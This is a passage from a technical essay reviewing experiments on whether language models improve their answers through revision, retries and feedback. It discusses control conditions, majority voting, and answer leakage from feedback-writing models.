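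Verma's models revised their own programs, whereas GPT-4o-mini revised the work of other, mostly weaker chatbots. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested this arrangement with newer models. A stronger model either answered from scratch or reviewed and improved a weaker model's draft, with no outside feedback. They added a condition in which the draft was an empty placeholder, such as a Python function that does nothing. One pair had Gemini Flash Lite writing drafts for GPT-5-mini, and the other had GPT-4o-mini writing drafts for Gemini Flash. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), very hard questions from many fields (HLE) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

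| Task and stronger model | Weak draft | From scratch | Revising an empty draft | Revising the weak draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| GPQA, Gemini Flash | 33.3% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| HLE, GPT-5-mini | 12.6% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| HLE, Gemini Flash | 11.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
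| LiveCodeBench, Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 43.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |

On the science questions, Gemini Flash's revisions were 54 points more accurate than the drafts, but it did slightly better still when it never saw the drafts. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the gain look like an effect of revision. On both sets of questions, replacing the weak drafts with an empty draft made no statistically significant difference.

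On programming problems, revising a real draft gave lower accuracy than revising an empty one, by 3.1 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.9 for Gemini Flash. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. We would expect this if the drafts anchored the models. But both kinds of revision were far better than starting from scratch. Replacing the direct request with a request to review an empty program raised accuracy by 26 points for one model and 43 for the other. Ning and colleagues think that the empty program gives the model a structure to complete. The instructions also changed, from solving the problem to carefully reviewing and correcting a solution, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the instructions.

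This is a problem for from-scratch controls in general. They remove the draft but usually also change the wording of the prompt, and on some tasks the wording matters more than anything in the draft. A developer who compared GPT-5-mini's revisions with its from-scratch programs would conclude that the weak drafts added 23 points, when a blank draft would have added 26. Liu and colleagues had no empty-draft condition, so it is unknown whether the prompts had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini in the chat logs.

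Staying close to a draft helps when the draft is good. Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles and had GPT-4o-mini revise Gemini Flash's answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the science questions was 34.3% from scratch and 57.6% with the stronger model's drafts. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they had several models revise one another's answers in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. On multiple-choice maths questions, only the strongest of the five, DeepSeek-R1, improved most of the others' answers, and it helped more when the original model was weaker. They conclude that models mostly replace an answer with the one they would have given anyway, which helps if the reviser is stronger and does harm if it isn't. On this view, the gain from a strong reviser is largely a generator effect, even when the reviser appears to be correcting another model's mistakes.

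### Chat logs and missing context

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real chats from WildChat and a related collection, which are much closer to ordinary conversation than multiple-choice questions or programming problems are. It compared models' responses when they could see the whole conversation with their responses when they could see only part of it. In one chat, a user who had received code for visualising data with UMAP later wrote "use t-SNE instead", a different method. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when it could see its earlier code, but got t-SNE right when it couldn't. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes the same tendency in simulated chats, where models relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers and wrote bloated new ones.

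Such examples show that anchoring happens in chats, but not how much it harms responses on average. When Huang and colleagues replaced every earlier answer with a one-sentence summary, the new responses were about 25% shorter and often as good as before or better. Removing the earlier answers completely, while keeping everything the user had written, lowered quality modestly. Earlier answers therefore seem to contain some useful material and a good deal that isn't useful.

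That last condition, with the user's messages but no old answers, would also have been informative in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o-mini could have received the request and the complaint without the draft. It only works for complaints that can be understood without the earlier answer. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for a storage system and then listed the amount of data, the hardware and the main goal. A model could use all of that without seeing the first proposal. Another user had asked for references and wrote "The second one is not working", which a model couldn't interpret without the list.

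Missing context can also distort the from-scratch control. Liu and colleagues' exchanges could start anywhere in a conversation, but the from-scratch generator received only one request from it. Huang and colleagues classified only 36.4% of the later user messages in their chats as self-contained. If the request were just "use t-SNE instead", neither GPT-4o-mini nor the reward model would have any information about what the user was working on. The reward model might then give a high score to a general introduction to t-SNE and a low one to a draft that correctly modified the user's code. This would exaggerate how often GPT-4o-mini beats the drafts, including on the random exchanges. It could also favour the from-scratch answer over the revision, because the revision would keep details from the draft that the reward model couldn't interpret.

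### Noisy and personal complaints

The poor filter also matters for the tie between the two new answers. If only 30% of the "complaints" were real, the average could hide a substantial benefit from the real ones. For example, the revision might beat the from-scratch answer on 70% of the exchanges with real complaints and 39% of the others, and it would still win only 48% overall. A message that says thanks or changes the topic gives GPT-4o-mini nothing it can use to improve the answer, but the prompt still contains the old draft. Liu and colleagues also assumed that each complaint was about the latest answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes go back to an earlier one.

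Personal complaints, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate make up about half of real feedback, should instead have favored the revisions. A model answering from scratch can't anticipate these complaints, so the revision should win easily when the judge is shown them. If the logs contain many of them, a tie is a worse result for the revisions than it looks. The revisions' disadvantage when the judge saw only the request is less worrying, because following one person's wishes can make an answer less suitable for everyone else.

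Which of the two scores matters depends on how the new answers will be used. A chatbot replying to the person who complained should do what that person asked. Someone collecting answers to train another model, as Liu and colleagues later did, needs answers that also suit people who never made the complaint.

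## Revising without feedback and simply trying again

The from-scratch control removes both the draft and the feedback. Two other controls also keep the generator the same but remove less. A no-feedback revision removes only the feedback, which isolates its effect. A *retry control* gives the same model as many attempts as it would get with feedback, but without the feedback. This matters when feedback comes in several rounds, because each round is also another chance to get the answer right.

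Extra attempts can raise the success rate a lot, even without feedback. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a program checks the answers. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will solve the problem within ten attempts 89% of the time, without using any information from its failed attempts.

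### Summaries revised with and without comments

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, ran an early experiment with a no-feedback revision. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised posts from Reddit, and paid annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each summary. The same model then revised its summaries with or without the comments. Other people ranked the results and checked whether each revision dealt with the annotator's main point:

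| Revision | Main point fixed | Preferred to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With feedback | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Best of five with feedback | 57.4% | 69.1% |

Comments raised the resolution rate by 18.8 points. A study without the middle control would have attributed all 49.6 points to them, even though the model fixed the main point in nearly a third of the summaries without being told what it was.

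The effect on overall preference was much smaller, at 4.5 points. Each of the two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so this difference could be due to chance. Covering one point better doesn't necessarily make the whole summary much better, especially if the revision without comments fixed something else.

The model picked the best of five revisions by judging which had followed the comment most closely. This added 7.8 points to the resolution rate, but Scheurer and colleagues didn't pick the best of five revisions written without feedback for comparison. The 7.8 points therefore combine the benefit of more attempts with the benefit of using the comment a second time.

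They also checked summaries that people had written from scratch, and 74.0% of these dealt with the main point. These summaries are an imperfect control for writing without feedback, because the annotator who wrote the comment on a post also wrote the new summary of it, and so already knew what they disliked about the model's version. Summaries by a different annotator would have been a fairer comparison.

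In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) used models instead of people to give feedback. They trained models to summarise what a text says about a topic, criticise the summary and revise it. Revisions based on a critique beat no-feedback revisions only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. That takes extra computation, which the no-feedback revisions could also have used. When the model instead wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the best, the results may have been better than with critiques. Picking the best of eight new summaries did about as well as using the best critique. The results were noisy, but Saunders and colleagues concluded that critiques may not be worth the computation they require.

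### Feedback that fills a gap in the request

Even with the generator and draft held fixed, feedback can improve a response simply by stating a requirement that the original request left unclear. One of the largest gains in Self-Refine came from a task in which the model had to write sentences using up to 30 given concepts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the original request didn't clearly say that every concept had to appear. The feedback made this clear by listing the missing concepts.

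"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" repeats Madaan and colleagues' task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts, using GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, the first answers covered 53.0% of the concepts and the refined answers covered 61.1%. When one added sentence asked the model to include all of the concepts, the first answers covered 81.8%, and refining them lowered this to 75.1%. The feedback had helped mainly by supplying an instruction missing from the original prompt, which a developer could add once for all users.

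*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and newer test with the same ambiguity. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 checked the answers, which passed only if they met every criterion. The 34 models had up to five turns. In one version they could revise or stop without any guidance, and in another they were told which criteria their last answer had failed. Two of the models were also tested in a third version, which showed them the whole checklist from the second turn on but not which criteria they had failed.

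| Model | First answer | Revised without guidance | Revised with the whole checklist | Revised with the failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | – | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | – | 98.4% |

Revising without guidance achieved almost nothing, so nearly all of the improvement in the last column came from feedback. But most of the feedback's effect came from telling the model the criteria. For Gemini, guidance added 63.4 points over unguided revision, and the bare checklist accounted for 44.5 of them, or 70%. For Llama, the checklist's share was 67%. A first answer written with the checklist might have done as well as several revisions, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

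The judge also scored answers with the same checklist that the guidance came from. High scores with guidance therefore show that models can meet criteria once they know them, not that the answers improved in ways the checklist left out. When models received only half of the criteria as feedback, they handled those well but still struggled with the other half.

The poor results without guidance are surprising, given that the large model fixed 86.3% of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted errors without feedback. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found that open models often recover from errors planted in their reasoning. A planted error is probably easier to fix because the model could have given the right answer in the first place. A model's own errors often involve gaps in its knowledge or a misunderstanding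 of what the user wanted. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how much no-feedback revision improves a model's own answers, and so understate the effect of feedback.

### One bit of feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues also showed how much a model can gain from hearing only whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 answered a question, reviewed its answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had no such help:

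| Questions | First answer | Stopping when correct | Without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

If revision stops as soon as an answer is correct, accuracy cannot fall, because the model only changes wrong answers. Without this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The instruction to look for problems may also have led it to switch answers on the common-sense questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on those questions fell only from 84.0% to 83.0%.

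Guessing could explain most of the gain on the common sense questions, even if the written reviews didn't help. Each question has five options, so a model that knows its first answer is wrong has four left. If it guessed among those at random without repeating an answer, it would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the experiment.

The information that a retry control gives the model therefore matters. If the experiment stops at the first correct answer, a request to try again also reveals that the previous answer was wrong, which is the same information that the vaguest kind of comment gives in the planted-error experiment.

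### Spending the same amount on new attempts

If nothing can check the answers, a model that tries several times needs a way to choose among the results. The usual method, called *self-consistency*, is a majority vote that keeps the most common final answer, and it has been hard to beat.

Huang, Chen and colleagues compared voting over independent answers with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and responded to one another's answers. After two rounds, the copies had written nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy on the school maths problems. A vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The debate was better than a single answer (76.7%), so it could look like a success in a comparison without the vote.

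Nine responses don't always take the same amount of computation, because critiques and discussions can be long. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every *token*, or piece of text, that a model generated, including its critiques. Mirzaei compared several prompting methods with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, testing models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of 150 maths problems. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, it scored lower than the vote, though some of these differences could have been due to chance.

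Larger models were better at choosing among their answers but not at rewriting them. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the best of its eight answers, it scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower on the two benchmarks than a vote among the same eight. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. But at that size, Self-Refine and a similar method with compulsory retries still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

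Mirzaei also found that the smallest model never retried under *Reflexion*, a method in which a model evaluates its own answer and tries again only if it marks the answer wrong. The model marked its answer correct every time, so Reflexion amounted to answering once. It scored well for its cost, and anyone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that reflection worked.

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of first revisions were wasted because they reproduced the draft word for word. Revising those drafts again would have changed nothing, since the models always chose the most likely next word when revising. Their method detects these repeats, keeps the draft's answer as a vote and starts a new attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter maths model, it scored 84.6% on one benchmark, compared with 81.5% without the new attempts. But a plain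 majority vote using the same amount of computation also scored 84.6%, and it did better on two other benchmarks by up to 7.3 points.

These results come mostly from small models and maths problems. A majority vote is easy to take over maths answers, but there is no obvious way to take one over eight sales charts or eight essays.

Choosing among programs doesn't require a vote when tests can identify a working one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs, read the error messages, explain what was wrong and repair the programs. The control generated the same number of programs, all as new attempts, and used the same tests. Varied first attempts mattered more than repeated repair. Ten first attempts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 new programs, while two first attempts with ten repairs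 each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 new programs.

Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, and Olausson and colleagues warn that this could exaggerate the benefit of repair. They repeated the analysis by counting tokens and found the same general pattern.

The quality of the explanations made a clearer difference. For 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, Olausson and colleagues collected comments from human programmers and had GPT-4 repair the code using either their comments or its own. Repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human comments and 33.3% with GPT-4's. The researchers found obvious mistakes in 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments and 7 of the programmers' 80. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to identify why its solution fails. If so, writing feedback to itself uses more computation without adding much information.

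### Ten attempts under three conditions

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared retrying, self-written feedback and feedback from other models in one experiment. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters on four sets of problems:

- Omni-MATH, with 512 olympiad maths problems
- Codeforces, with 512 competitive programming problems
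- BBEH Linguini, with 300 puzzles about unfamiliar languages
- ARC-AGI-1, with 400 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids

The generator first answers without feedback, and a program called a *verifier* checks the answer. If it is wrong, the feedback writer points out the most important mistake without giving the answer, and the generator tries again. This repeats until the generator succeeds or has made ten attempts. To save computation, the main experiment showed the models only the problem and the most recent exchange.

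In the retry condition, nobody comments. The generator is simply asked to revise its previous solution and correct it. In the second condition, the generator's own model writes the feedback. The third uses whichever of the 13 models turned out to be the best feedback writer for that generator. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose between the first attempt and the tenth, averaged over generators:

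| Problems | Retrying | Self-written feedback | Best feedback writer | Retrying as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 50% |

Retrying without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain from the best feedback. Without this comparison, feedback's contribution would have appeared about twice as large as it was. The remaining gain was still large. On Omni-MATH, the best feedback raised scores 16.2 points above retrying alone.

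Self-written feedback added only 1.5 to 6.0 points, with the larger gains on Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1. On those two benchmarks, the feedback writer also saw a report from the verifier, such as which test had failed or where the grids differed, so its comments included information from outside the model. An abstract for the ICML version of *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* describes the advantage of self-written feedback as "often small".

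Results also varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, self-written feedback led to higher final accuracy than retrying for six models and lower accuracy for six, with one tie. Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 by retrying, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 with feedback and 14.3 by retrying. Qwen solved only about 10% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with about 45% for the smaller Gemma4-E4B. It may have had trouble finishing its answers or putting them in the required format, so some of its improvement may come from fixing those problems rather than from better mathematics.

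### Two inconsistencies in the results

Cupiał and colleagues write that retrying gave slightly higher final accuracy than self-written feedback on BBEH Linguini, and they give −1.2 points as the lowest difference on any of the four sets. Their summary table shows the opposite for BBEH, with 12.0% for retrying and 12.6% for self-written feedback. The table is probably right, because averaging the 13 models' separate results gives the same two numbers. The difference is small either way, about two puzzles in 300 according to the table and about four according to the text.

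The other, more important inconsistency is in the first attempts. These happen before any feedback, so a model should do about equally well on them in every condition. But on ARC-AGI-1, Gemma4-31B scored 10.5% on first attempts in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-written feedback condition. Something other than feedback must have caused this difference.

Final accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 is 8.7 points higher with self-written feedback than with retrying, but only about 5 points higher without Gemma4-31B. Leaving out that model barely changes the average gains in the table, and retrying still gives about half of the best gain. Gains are therefore a safer measure than final accuracy here.

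### How fair is the retry condition?

The retry condition still includes some feedback, because the generator revises only when the verifier has rejected its answer. This is like a user replying "that's wrong" until the answer is right. The 16.2 points on Omni-MATH therefore measure what a good comment adds to that reply, and the gain over no feedback at all could be larger. The 20.7 points from retrying also depend on the verifier, because without it the model would have no signal for when to stop.

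Choosing the best feedback writer after seeing the scores makes feedback look better than it is, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. With 512 problems and an accuracy near 60%, one standard error is about 2.2 points. If all 13 writers were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 1.67 standard errors too high, or 3.6 points. The real bias is probably smaller because the writers do differ. Gemma4-26B was the best writer for 10 of the 13 generators on Omni-MATH, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. Choosing the writer on half of the problems and measuring the gain on the other half would remove the bias.

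Feedback also uses more tokens. Ten attempts with feedback can involve nine comments, each up to 8,192 tokens long on most of the problem sets, so a retry condition with the same budget might allow up to 19 attempts. The extra nine attempts would probably not add much. Across all pairings of generators and feedback writers, the first five attempts produced 71% to 87% of the total gain. If retrying levels off in a similar way, attempts six to ten contributed at most about 6 of the 20.7 points it gained on Omni-MATH, and attempts 11 to 19 should contribute less. Even after subtracting 6 points for the budget and 3.6 for the choice of feedback writer, more than 6 of the 16.2 points remain.

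A harder problem is that the retry condition made models revise their failed answers instead of starting again. Verma found that small models did worse on retries when they could see their failed programs, and Bilal and colleagues' models often copied their drafts unchanged. Cupiał and colleagues' models generated words partly at random, so they would have copied less, but seeing a wrong answer could still have made them less likely to find the right one. Ten fresh attempts might have solved more problems than ten revisions. If so, extra attempts account for more of the gain than the 43% to 56% in the table, and some of the apparent benefit of good feedback comes from helping a model abandon an approach it would not have taken in a fresh attempt.

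## When the feedback itself comes from a stronger model

On the olympiad problems in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, the gain from the best feedback writer's comments was 16.2 points larger than the gain from retrying. The generator was the same in both conditions, so a stronger generator can't explain the difference. But the comments usually came from another model, often a more capable one. A feedback writer that can solve the problem may put its solution in the comment, and the generator only has to copy it.

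Comments written by the generator's own model offer a first check, because they don't draw on another model's abilities. The table divides the advantage over retrying into the part that a model's own comments achieved and the part added by switching to the best feedback writer, in percentage points:

| Problems | Own comments, compared with retrying | Best feedback writer, compared with own comments |
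|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Codeforces | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| BBEH Linguini | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Changing the feedback writer accounts for 52% to 85% of the advantage, although picking the best of 13 writers afterwards somewhat inflates the figures in the second column.

Comments from a stronger model helped some weak generators a great deal. Llama 3.2 1B solved 1.8% of the programming problems by retrying, 1.6% with its own comments and 21.3% with comments from GPT-OSS-120B. Because Llama almost never solves these problems alone, it probably got much of the method from the comments. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 68% of the same problems on its first attempt, so having it write the programs itself would have produced far more working ones.

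### Three things a comment can contain

Suppose the generator has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It adds 33 and 20 and answers 53, but the correct answer is 47. As with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted errors, a comment could indicate only that something is wrong ("that's not right"), identify the mistake ("you counted the multiples of 15 twice") or give the answer ("it's 47"). All three can lead to a correct revision, but only the first two require the generator to do any mathematics.

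*In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines *answer leakage* as any explicit revelation of the correct answer in the feedback. This definition is easy to apply but narrow. For example, the feedback "There are six multiples of 15, so subtract 6 from 53" would not count as leakage because it doesn't mention 47, but it leaves the generator only a subtraction to do.

Something similar happened in an example dialogue from Cupiał and colleagues. In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemma4-31B had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross, and it reflected some copies that it should have rotated. The feedback writer, GPT-OSS-120B, listed the correct rotation for each arm of the cross and explained how the dimensions would change. Gemma's next attempt was correct. The feedback didn't include the finished grid, but it gave the rule, and these puzzles test whether a solver can work out the rule. Feedback writers didn't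 receive the answers in the main experiment, so GPT-OSS-120B presumably worked out the rule itself.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how much comments add to the bare news of an error. Their generators had up to ten attempts at each problem. In one condition they heard only that the answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini commented on each failed attempt after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. These comments raised final accuracy by the following amounts over the bare news:

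| Generator | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 points | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 points | 13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 points | 10.6 points |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight of them. A filter replaced the final answer with a placeholder when the complete answer appeared in a comment, but left the intermediate steps alone, so the advice to subtract 6 from 53 would have passed. The gains therefore combine the effect of a diagnosis with the effect of any steps that GPT-4.1 mini passed on from the worked solution.

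In a third condition, the generator's own model wrote the comments, with the same access to answers and solutions as GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's comments generally worked better. This comparison isolates the feedback model's skill much more cleanly, because both models were given the answers.

Even so, a comment that contains most of the solution doesn't guarantee a correct revision. Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still failed after ten attempts. On four sets of problems, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of the failures to the generator not following clear and accurate feedback.

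### Thirteen models in both roles

Cupiał and colleagues also tested how much depends on the generator and how much on the feedback writer. They paired each of their 13 models with every model, including itself, which gave 169 pairs for each set of problems. They then calculated how well the identity of the generator alone, or of the feedback writer alone, predicted the gain between the first and tenth attempts:

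| Problems | Variation explained by generator | Variation explained by feedback writer | Average gap between best and worst writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 85.8% | 9.3% | 15.8 points |
| Codeforces | 82.7% | 9.7% | 16.3 points |
| BBEH Linguini | 79.9% | 13.2% | 11.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96.3% | 1.2% | 9.0 points |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different ranges, 77.1% to 96.5% for the generator and 1.3% to 12.4% for the feedback writer, but the conclusion is the same.

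Every generator was paired with every feedback writer, so the two shares can be added and the order of the factors doesn't matter, unlike in the planted-error experiment. Particular pairings and chance account for only the remaining 2.5% to 7.6%, so a feedback writer that was good for one generator was usually good for the others too.

Feedback still matters. The last column shows a large gap in final accuracy, 9 to 16 points, between the best and worst feedback writers for the same generator. The feedback writer's share of the variation is small because generators differed even more.

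Some of those differences come from retrying rather than from using feedback. The gain over ten attempts includes what a generator would have gained by retrying, which ranged from 7.4 to 49.6 points on Omni-MATH. Across the 13 models, the gain from retrying correlates at 0.75 with the gain from the best feedback. Cupiał and colleagues interpret the generator's large share as evidence that the ability to use feedback is the main bottleneck. A fairer test would subtract each generator's retry gain first.

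The best solvers were not always the best feedback writers. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the models by first-attempt accuracy and, for each generator, by how much their feedback helped. The average rank correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.21 on Omni-MATH to 0.56 on Codeforces (0.53 in the appendix), where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. When two feedback writers differed in first-attempt accuracy, the weaker solver gave more helpful feedback in 29% to 41% of cases.

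However, first-attempt accuracy may be a poor measure of a model's ability. Gemma4-26B gave the best feedback for most generators on Omni-MATH, but it solved only about 24% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 55.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Using its own feedback, it eventually reached 67.2%. If many of its first attempts failed because they were unfinished or in the wrong format, it was much better at mathematics than its rank suggests, and the low correlation understates the link between solving problems and writing useful feedback.

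### Telling the feedback writer the answer

Information that the feedback writer has and the generator lacks is called *privileged information*. It could be a correct answer or a worked solution. Cupiał and colleagues tested its effect with the four Gemma models in both roles, with up to five earlier rounds visible. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten attempts:

| Problems | Information added | Without it | With it |
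|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | Answer | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Omni-MATH | Answer | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Answer | 30.3% | 32.8% |
| Codeforces | Reference solution | 54.7% | 55.6% |

The effect was largest on the language puzzles, where accuracy at the tenth attempt rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. Models rarely solve these puzzles by themselves, so a feedback writer without the answer often can't tell what went wrong. On Codeforces, the feedback writer already had a report of which tests had failed, and the reference solution added almost nothing. On Omni-MATH, a full solution was no more useful than just the answer (47.1% against 47.5%).

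The jump on the language puzzles could come from better diagnoses or from leaked answers. To check for leaks on Omni-MATH and BBEH Linguini, with Gemma4-26B as the generator, Cupiał and colleagues gave another language model the correct solution, the draft and the comment, and asked whether the comment revealed information that made the problem trivial. No more than 5% of comments leaked such information. Leaks were less common when the feedback writer didn't have the answer, and the differences were mostly among the smaller models.

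Even a 5% leak rate can matter, because a generator that keeps failing receives nine comments. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Without the answer, the Gemma models left 80.5% of the language puzzles unsolved. Leaks on 37% of those would add about 30 points if the generator used every one, slightly more than the actual increase of 26.8 points.

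The true contribution is probably much smaller, because 5% was the highest rate and a feedback writer that leaks an answer once may well leak the same one again. But the audit doesn't rule out that leaks explain a good part of the increase, and it didn't cover comments that give away the method. A more informative audit would report the share of *solved* problems in which any earlier comment had leaked the answer, and recalculate the gain without those problems.

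### Accurate judgments and useful comments

Knowing whether a draft is wrong is not enough to write a useful comment on it. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained feedback writers on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. They tested them on answers to the 2025 AIME, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator:

| Feedback writer | Correct judgments | Accuracy after revision |
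|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on critiques | 80.6% | 15.0% |

With a stronger generator, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the share of accurate judgments rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but accuracy after revision fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Tang and colleagues found that the comments often restated the problem or located an error without explaining how to fix it. Some comments contained the right verdict but faulty reasoning.

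Judging these answers was also easier than it looks, because Qwen2.5-14B got 85.6% of them wrong. If the measure is simple accuracy, rejecting every answer would have scored higher than the trained feedback writer.

Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Rewarding correct judgments brought accuracy after revision to 18.5%, and a second stage that also rewarded successful revisions brought it to 21.2%. The second stage also meant more training, so the new reward may not account for all of the extra 2.7 points. For the stronger generator, the second stage added 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and nothing on two other sets of problems.

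Rewarding successful revisions also encourages critiques that leak the correct answer, because stating the answer will earn the reward at least as reliably as explaining the mistake. Tang and colleagues filtered leaking critiques out of the examples used in the first stage of training, but the reward includes no penalty for leaking.

If a weaker model's comments help as much as a stronger one's, the gain is less likely to come from the commenter's superior solving ability. *Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang et al., 2025) varied the strength of the models that wrote the code, commented on it and revised it. In some cases, weaker models' feedback was as effective as stronger models'. Feedback and revision consistently improved results on two of three programming benchmarks, APPS and DS-1000. On the third, MBPP, feedback mainly helped when a weaker model had written the draft.

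Leakage is still possible with a weaker feedback writer, since a weak model can know the answer to a problem that a strong one got wrong. A smaller model can also be better at the relevant skill. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter feedback writer whose comments raised a 72-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 77.0% to 82.0% on a set of 500 maths problems. Comments from the same small model before this training lowered accuracy to 76.2%. But the trained version was better at finding errors than the 72-billion-parameter model, scoring 67.1 against 54.6 on a combined measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

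### Keeping the answer out of the comments

The DeepCritic experiments also show that instructions alone don't prevent leakage. One comparison model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was told to stop at the first mistake in a solution, but it frequently continued to the end and wrote the correct answer. Its comments raised a 7-billion-parameter generator's score from 74.0% to 80.0%, while those from DeepCritic's own feedback writer raised it to 77.2%. *DeepCritic* lists the 80.0% result separately under "answer leakage". Without that label, this model would have appeared to give the best feedback, even though it was solving the problems itself.

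Researchers can remove leaks after the comments are written. The filter in *Feedback Friction* masks final answers, and *In-Place Feedback* also deletes passages that expose the solution. Researchers can also drop leaking comments from the analysis, as in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), a study of how people revise their answers after reading a model's comments. Dropping comments can make a comparison unfair. If one feedback writer leaks mostly on hard questions, for example, it is left with an easier set. Replacing a leaking comment with a new one for the same draft avoids this problem.

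A stricter approach is to limit the information given to the feedback writer. Cupiał and colleagues' main experiment withholds the correct answer, but a strong model may still solve the problem. In one experiment in *In-Place Feedback*, a model edits the reasoning in a draft to match the feedback but never receives the logic puzzle, which makes it harder for that model to add its own reasoning.

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the format of the feedback. The feedback on a summary consists of labels for faulty sentences and missing key facts, assigned by either an 8-billion- or a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model can label more accurately, but it can't include a rewritten summary in its feedback. A label for a missing fact still reveals what to add.

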